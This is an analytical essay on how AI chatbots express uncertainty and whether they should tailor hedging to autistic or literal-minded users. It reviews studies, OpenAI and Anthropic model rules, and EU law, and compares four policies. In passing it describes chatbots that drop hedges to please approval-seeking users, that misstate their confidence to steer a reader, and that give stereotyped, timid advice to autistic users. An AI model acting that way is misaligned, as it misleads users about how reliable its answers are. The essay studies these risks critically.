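*Wrong with Confidence* reports tests in which models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The published figures imply that about 44% of all the answers were wrong, including about 64% of the hedged answers and 40% of the unhedged ones, so these hedges were a weak guide to whether an answer was wrong.

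If the models had hedged every answer, both percentages would have been 100% and the ratio would have been 1. Hedged answers would have been wrong 44% of the time, the same as answers overall. At first, constant hedging might make people more careful in general. But people who discover that hedged answers are no worse than average have good reason to ignore the hedges, as bilingual readers seem to have learned to do in Japanese. A literal reader who keeps taking them seriously will check some answers unnecessarily, and neither kind of reader will be able to tell which hedges signal serious uncertainty.

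## Whether AI should adapt its hedging to the user

A chatbot that hedges only its doubtful answers could word those hedges differently for different readers. Suppose it is 70% sure that Asian elephants came first. When it writes "It's probably Asian elephants", Maya reads that as a 70% chance and Tom reads it as 95%. If it told Tom "There's about a 70% chance that it's Asian elephants", both of them would understand how sure it is.

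The argument for adapting to the reader goes like this:

1. The same words produce different beliefs in different readers.
2. A chatbot should aim to give each reader an accurate belief about how likely its answer is to be right.
3. It can learn how a given reader takes its words.
4. So it should adjust its words to the reader.

People already adapt how they express uncertainty to the person they're talking to. A doctor might give one patient a percentage and tell another that a side effect is about as likely as rolling a six on a die.

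### How well the premises hold up

People disagree widely about what "likely" and "probably" mean. But an AI can remove much of that disagreement by stating the numbers, without knowing anything about the reader. When Wintle and colleagues put the numerical range right after each phrase, 82% of people's best estimates fell inside the phrase's official range. Adapting to the reader could improve at most the other 18% of estimates, and some of those readers would probably misread any wording.

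The premise is also about individuals. Without evidence that autistic and non-autistic adults interpret a written "probably" differently, it does not justify choosing words based on a person's diagnosis.

The second premise is more open to dispute. People usually want to make a good decision, and accurate beliefs don't guarantee one. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matched the model's confidence didn't raise participants' scores, but they couldn't check other sources. Someone at home who learns that an answer is doubtful can check another source.

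A more serious objection is that manipulation works by choosing words for their effect on a particular person. A chatbot that can predict which phrase will make Tom cautious can also predict which phrase will make him buy something. One reply is that good teachers choose words for their effect too, and people accept this because the teachers are trying to convey the truth and could explain their choices. That reply works only if the chatbot is designed to be accurate and users can find out that it adapts its wording to them.

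There is a little evidence on whether tailoring makes an AI more persuasive. In the flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues had some versions of the assistant explain its points with examples from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Tailoring made no detectable difference to how many people changed their decisions, and the version that shifted people's confidence most was neutral in tone and untailored. This is mildly reassuring, but the assistant told participants it was using their background, did not learn from their reactions, and tailored its examples rather than how certain it sounded.

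The third premise is the weakest. A chatbot can observe whether someone asks "Are you sure?" or clicks on a source, but it usually can't see a search in another window or a question to a colleague. The same behaviour can also have several causes. Tom may leave an answer unchecked because he took "probably" as near certainty, trusts chatbots, is in a hurry or already knew about the elephants. A percentage would help in the first case and make little difference in the others.

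Learning from behaviour is also slow. If someone checks about half of the hedged answers they see, the 95% margin of error on that rate after n answers is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

After 25 answers, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 10 points takes about 96 answers. At one hedged answer a day, that would take a person more than three months, and by then a new model might word things differently. Asking the user "When I write 'probably', what chance do you think I mean?" would be much quicker. Since each person tends to read a phrase consistently, a few such questions could be enough.

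A chatbot that learns from users' approval could learn to hedge too little, because people tend to rate answers lower when they express doubt. If it adjusted its wording to please each user, it would remove the most hedges for the people who most enjoy certainty.

Even a chatbot that could learn how each person reads should not necessarily adapt its hedging to them. Adapting would have to help users more than a clear standard for everyone does, and the extra benefit would have to justify collecting the data and sometimes guessing wrong about people.

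### Changing the words without changing the confidence

Following the argument for adaptation literally could lead a chatbot to lie. The chatbot would choose whatever message makes a particular reader as confident in an answer as the chatbot is.

A sceptical reader might take 20 percentage points off any figure a chatbot gives. If the chatbot is 70% sure, it has to misstate its confidence as "90%" for this reader to end up believing 70%. Anyone the reader forwards the message to will be misled, and a friend who asked the same question may get a different number. If the reader finds out and starts taking off 40 points, the chatbot would have to write "110%" to convey the same confidence.

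Honesty requires a second condition. If S(m) is the confidence that the message states in its ordinary sense, the chatbot must also keep S(m) = q. Several messages meet that condition when q is 70%:

- "It's likely to be Asian elephants (about 70%)."
- "About 7 in 10 of my answers to questions like this are right."
- "There's about a 30% chance that it isn't Asian elephants."

The chatbot can honestly pick whichever of these a reader understands best. If the sceptic still gives the answer only a 50% chance of being right, the chatbot can explain how often the answers it rated at 70% have turned out right, but it can't honestly raise the number.

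Many people would accept "probably" for both 60% and 85%, so a chatbot could sound surer to one person than to another without writing anything strictly false. To check for this, a tester can ask "What percentage is that?" after each version, and the chatbot should give the same number every time. The chatbot should also mention doubt equally often to everyone. If it hedges 70% answers for Maya but states them flatly for Tom, Tom will hear them as certain, even if he would have got the right figure by asking.

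Removing a hedge like "might" can change how confident a statement is, or only how polite it is. Shortening "You might try setting a timer" to "Try setting a timer" makes the advice less polite but doesn't change it. Changing "This might interact with your tablets" to "This interacts with your tablets" presents a possible interaction as certain.

### What happened to hedges when models had a neurodivergent profile

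That difference matters for the only direct evidence on how AI models change their hedging for neurodivergent users. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* introduced NDBench, a set of 576 answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 24 questions covered planning tasks, technical explanations, personal distress and requests for help acting "normal".

Each model answered every question under three conditions. In the first, it had no system prompt (background instructions given before the conversation). In the second, the system prompt described an invented user who was autistic, had ADHD, was dyslexic, or was autistic with ADHD. The third added four directions to that prompt, including breaking tasks into small steps and not advising users to hide their traits.

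Without a profile, the models used about two *softeners* (words such as "maybe", "perhaps", "might" and "could") per answer. With a profile, they used fewer than 0.5, whether or not the prompt also contained the four directions. The answers got longer, by an average of 39 tokens (words or parts of words) with the profile alone and 84 with both the profile and the directions.

The diagnosis may not have caused the drop. Each profile also stated the user's preferences for communication, format, detail and tone, and the autistic profile was labeled "Autism-direct". A model asked for direct answers will probably write "perhaps" less often for any user. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving models only the diagnosis or only the preferences.

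The study also did not test whether the missing hedges were warranted. A program counted hedging words, so "You could set a timer" and "This could be an allergic reaction" each counted as one hedge. Most of the questions were requests for advice or support, and many of the missing hedges may have been mere politeness, which a literal reader might prefer to do without. If some of them expressed real doubt, the answers became overconfident for the users this debate is about. The published counts are consistent with either explanation, but the answers are public, so someone could classify the hedges by hand.

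The figure of 576 also overstates the amount of independent evidence. With no system prompt, the four profiles make no difference, so the 192 baseline answers came from only 48 combinations of model and question. The researchers used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, so many of the baseline answers were probably close copies of one another. This repetition is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 75%, which appeared in both models.

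The profile alone barely changed how far the answers encouraged users to hide their traits. Two AI judges scored this from 0 to 4. Claude averaged 0.56 without a profile and 0.58 with one, and GPT-5 averaged 0.78 and 0.76. The scores fell only when the prompt explicitly told the models not to give such advice, to 0.31 for Claude and 0.50 for GPT-5. No neurodivergent people rated the answers, so the study can't show which version they would have preferred or understood better.

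### How disclosing autism changed the advice itself

Disclosing a diagnosis can also change what a model recommends. In a study of 345,000 responses, Wohn and colleagues built dilemmas around 12 stereotypes about autistic people, such as that they are introverted, obsessive or honest. Each dilemma offered a choice, such as joining colleagues for drinks or going home to rest. Six models answered 120 versions for each stereotype, with and without a statement that the user was autistic.

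Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Most of the models more often told autistic users to decline invitations, avoid confrontation, stay at home instead of going on a date and stick with what they already knew. DeepSeek-V3 became nearly four times as likely to recommend the familiar option, such as a favourite film over something new. Disclosure had little effect on the advice in dilemmas about intelligence, meanness or honesty.

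The researchers also had users describe a trait, as in "I have poor social skills", or its opposite. These descriptions significantly changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations. The dilemmas where advice was most sensitive to a trait description were often not the ones most sensitive to disclosure of autism, with average correlations between 0.01 and 0.33 depending on the model. This suggests that models didn't simply treat "I am autistic" as a list of stereotypical traits. Users therefore can't easily predict how a model will respond to a diagnosis, but describing a particular trait or need has a more reliable effect.

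The 11 autistic adults interviewed disagreed about whether this caution was supportive or infantilizing, and some of the critics worried that it would keep vulnerable people from company they needed. One said the model "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". Another thought one of the stereotyped responses was blunt but "not necessarily wrong", because many autistic people do have trouble when logic and emotion clash.

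All 11 participants had a formal autism diagnosis, but some never used chatbots, and the researchers chose the examples participants saw. Eleven people are enough to show that autistic adults disagree, but not how many hold each view. This disagreement is a problem for any policy based on diagnosis, since a chatbot that treated all 11 alike would have annoyed some of them.

Wohn and colleagues measured recommendations, not expressions of doubt, and newer models may behave differently from these six. But the result suggests a risk for adaptive hedging. A developer who tells a model to "be clearer for autistic users" may get clearer sentences and more timid advice, so an audit would have to check both the wording and the advice.

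### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules allow

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave. Neither set appears to include a rule about people who take statements literally, but both cover honesty and adapting to users.

OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), in its October 2025 version, lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the damage from a model's errors. It ranks a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome for a user, below a hedged wrong answer or no answer. Under the spec, the model should express doubt in everyday language and give a percentage only if the user asks or a number would clearly be useful. That default is unhelpful for someone who has trouble interpreting "probably", though they can easily change it by asking for percentages.

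According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline. Guidelines are the weakest of OpenAI's rules, and a model may set one aside when the context implies that the user wants something else. A profile that asks for directness could count as such a context, which might explain why softeners disappeared in NDBench, but nobody has tested this.

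OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also removed most of its detailed rules on style, so that style can adapt to what people prefer. Treating honesty and style separately is close to the distinction between confidence and wording, because a user's taste can determine how the model writes but not how sure it is.

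The revised rules also cover how a model should treat what it knows about a user. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the changes, describes several that bear on adaptive hedging:

- The model should distinguish what a user has told it from what it has inferred.
- It shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference.
- An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank.
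- If users ask how it used information about them, it should answer fully and accurately.

If someone writes "I'm autistic, and I like percentages", they have stated a preference for percentages. The model might also infer that they want blunt answers, but it should give that inference less weight than the stated preference.

One of OpenAI's examples covers a user whose new request conflicts with an earlier one. The user once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now asks for a chocolate lava cake. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) reports that OpenAI counts both ordering the cake without comment and flatly refusing as mistakes. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception. When a reader seems to have missed a chatbot's hedging, the chatbot could likewise ask, "Would you like me to put a number on how sure I am?"

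OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Hedging for a user who has asked for plain answers is a difficult case because the user's preference conflicts with the model's duty to be truthful about its uncertainty. The lava cake example doesn't settle which should take priority. The best reading is probably that the model should still state its doubt, but briefly, as in "Asian elephants, about 70% sure."

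Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" these rules for how they should behave. When OpenAI tested how well its models followed an earlier version of the rules, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s out of 100. That score measures overall compliance, so a model could score well and still express uncertainty badly.

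In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and to avoid expressing beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also says Claude shouldn't create false impressions through technically true statements. If Claude had good reason to think a reader would take "probably" as a promise, using the word anyway would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

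The constitution also gives Claude latitude over framing and emphasis, and lets users ask for things such as blunter feedback. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. Adapting hedging to the user would pass that test if Claude did it openly, but might not if it did so secretly. The closest rule on guessing about people is Anthropic's instruction not to make unfounded assumptions about a user's age from indirect or inconclusive signs. The same caution would make sense for autism, although the rule doesn't mention it.

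### How far EU law reaches

Two European Union laws are relevant. One restricts AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities and the other restricts the use of health data.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system is meant to materially distort the person's behaviour, or has that effect, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It can apply even if the company didn't intend the harm.

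Autism can count as a disability under the Act, which borrows a broad definition from EU accessibility law. That definition covers long-term impairments that, together with barriers in society, may hinder someone from taking part on equal terms. Neither taking statements literally nor trusting people readily is a disability in itself, so a literal reader with no disability would have to rely on another part of the law.

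An ordinary confident error probably falls outside the ban. A chatbot that sounds equally sure with everyone doesn't obviously exploit anybody's disability, and a wrong answer about elephants is not significant harm. The ban would be much more likely to apply if a lender's chatbot detected that a customer with an intellectual disability accepted unhedged statements, then left out hedges to sell them a loan they couldn't repay. Adapting hedges to help people notice uncertainty has the opposite aim, but it would need the same information about the customer, which is a good reason to limit who can use that information and for what.

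No published ruling appears to apply the ban to how a chatbot words its confidence. Many cases fall between the elephant and loan examples, such as when an autistic user follows poor medical advice because it sounded certain. A court would have to decide whether "exploits" applies to them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more likely to affect adaptive hedging in practice. Article 9 forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, and the most relevant exception here is the person's explicit consent. Health data includes information about a disability, so a stored note that a user is autistic would normally count.

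A guess about a user's diagnosis would probably also qualify as sensitive data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information which reveals a sensitive fact indirectly has the same protection as information which states it directly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it ruled that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A company that labelled users "probably autistic" from their writing would therefore have trouble avoiding these rules by arguing that the label was only a statistical estimate.

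Users who mention a diagnosis in a chat have chosen to share it, but explicit consent has to cover a specific purpose. Someone who writes "I'm autistic, how do I ask my boss for a quieter desk?" has asked for advice about getting a quieter desk, and hasn't clearly agreed to let the AI store the diagnosis and use it to reword every later answer.

Other kinds of adaptation raise fewer difficulties. People choose a "Show percentages" setting for many reasons, so it reveals almost nothing about their health, while a setting called "Autism mode" reveals a great deal. A record of how often someone opens sources is personal data, so the company still needs a lawful basis for keeping it and must tell users about it. The record could become health data if the company used it to work out who was autistic.

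### Four policies compared

A developer who wants to protect literal readers could use one explicit standard of hedging for everyone, let users choose a setting, or adjust the hedging to each user's behaviour or diagnosis.

| Policy | Accuracy | Stereotyping | Privacy | Autonomy | Ease of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One explicit standard for everyone | Good if the model's estimates are good, though some people misread numbers | Very low | Needs no personal data | Limited, since everyone gets the same format | Easy, with one version to test |
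| A setting the user chooses | Better for people who know what helps them, no change for those who never use it | Low if the options describe wording and not types of people | Stores only a preference | High | Fairly easy, with a few fixed versions |
| Adjustment to observed behaviour | Doubtful, because the same behaviour has several causes | Low at first, but the system may sort users into crude types | Needs a lasting record of behaviour | Low unless users can see it and switch it off | Hard, because the wording keeps changing |
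| Adjustment to a disclosed or inferred diagnosis | Poor, because a diagnosis is weak evidence of how someone reads a hedge | High | Uses health data | Low, especially if the system guesses | Easy to audit with invented users, hard to test on real ones |

The explicit standard should come first because it helps people whom no system would identify as needing it, including non-autistic people who take chatbots literally and anyone new to a particular chatbot. It might mean expressing confidence as a word followed by a percentage in brackets and, for important answers, giving the user something to check. Its main weakness is that it gives percentages even to people who struggle with them.

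A setting would fix that for the people who use it. Many wouldn't, judging by the experiment in which about half of the participants who could open a definition never did. Those people would still depend on the default, so a setting can improve on a good default but can't replace it. The options should include example sentences, because people may not know whether they want "calibrated language" but can easily say which of two sentences they find clearer.

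A user's behaviour could still be a reason to offer the setting. After someone has asked "How sure are you?" several times, the chatbot could write, "Would you like me to include a percentage from now on?" The user decides, and the chatbot doesn't have to know why they asked. This also makes the chatbot less likely to nag people who don't check because they already know the answer. OpenAI's revised rules warn against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture, as 日本時事新聞 notes, and repeated reminders to check would soon become one.

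Guessing whether a user is autistic is the worst of these policies. A system that judged from writing alone would be impressive if it correctly flagged 90% of autistic users and wrongly flagged only 10% of others. But among 1,000 users, 20 of them autistic, it would flag 18 autistic people and 98 others. Fewer than one in six of the flagged users would be autistic, and many of those autistic users wouldn't read hedges more literally than other people do.

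When a user discloses a diagnosis, the chatbot no longer has to guess at it, but may still have to guess what the user wants. Someone who writes "I'm autistic, so please tell me exactly how sure you are" has given a clear instruction, and the chatbot should follow it as it would for anyone else. If the user writes only "I'm autistic", they haven't asked for fewer hedges or more cautious advice, so the chatbot can ask what would help or answer in its usual way.

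Developers could test much of this without recruiting participants. They could ask a model the same factual questions with no user profile, with only a diagnosis, and with only a stated preference, and have it give its confidence as a percentage after each answer. The wording could differ across the three conditions, but the percentages and the share of answers that mention doubt should stay the same. The two existing audits each did part of this. NDBench counted softeners but didn't check what they meant, and Wohn and colleagues isolated the effect of disclosure but didn't measure doubt.

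Developers would need to test adaptation with real users to find out whether it helps. They could randomly give some people the explicit standard and others an adaptive version, then compare how often each group relied on right and wrong answers. The adaptive version has to be compared with a good fixed standard because almost any policy that shows doubt clearly would look like an improvement over today's plain statements. Developers could then mistake the effect of the percentages alone for a benefit of adaptation.
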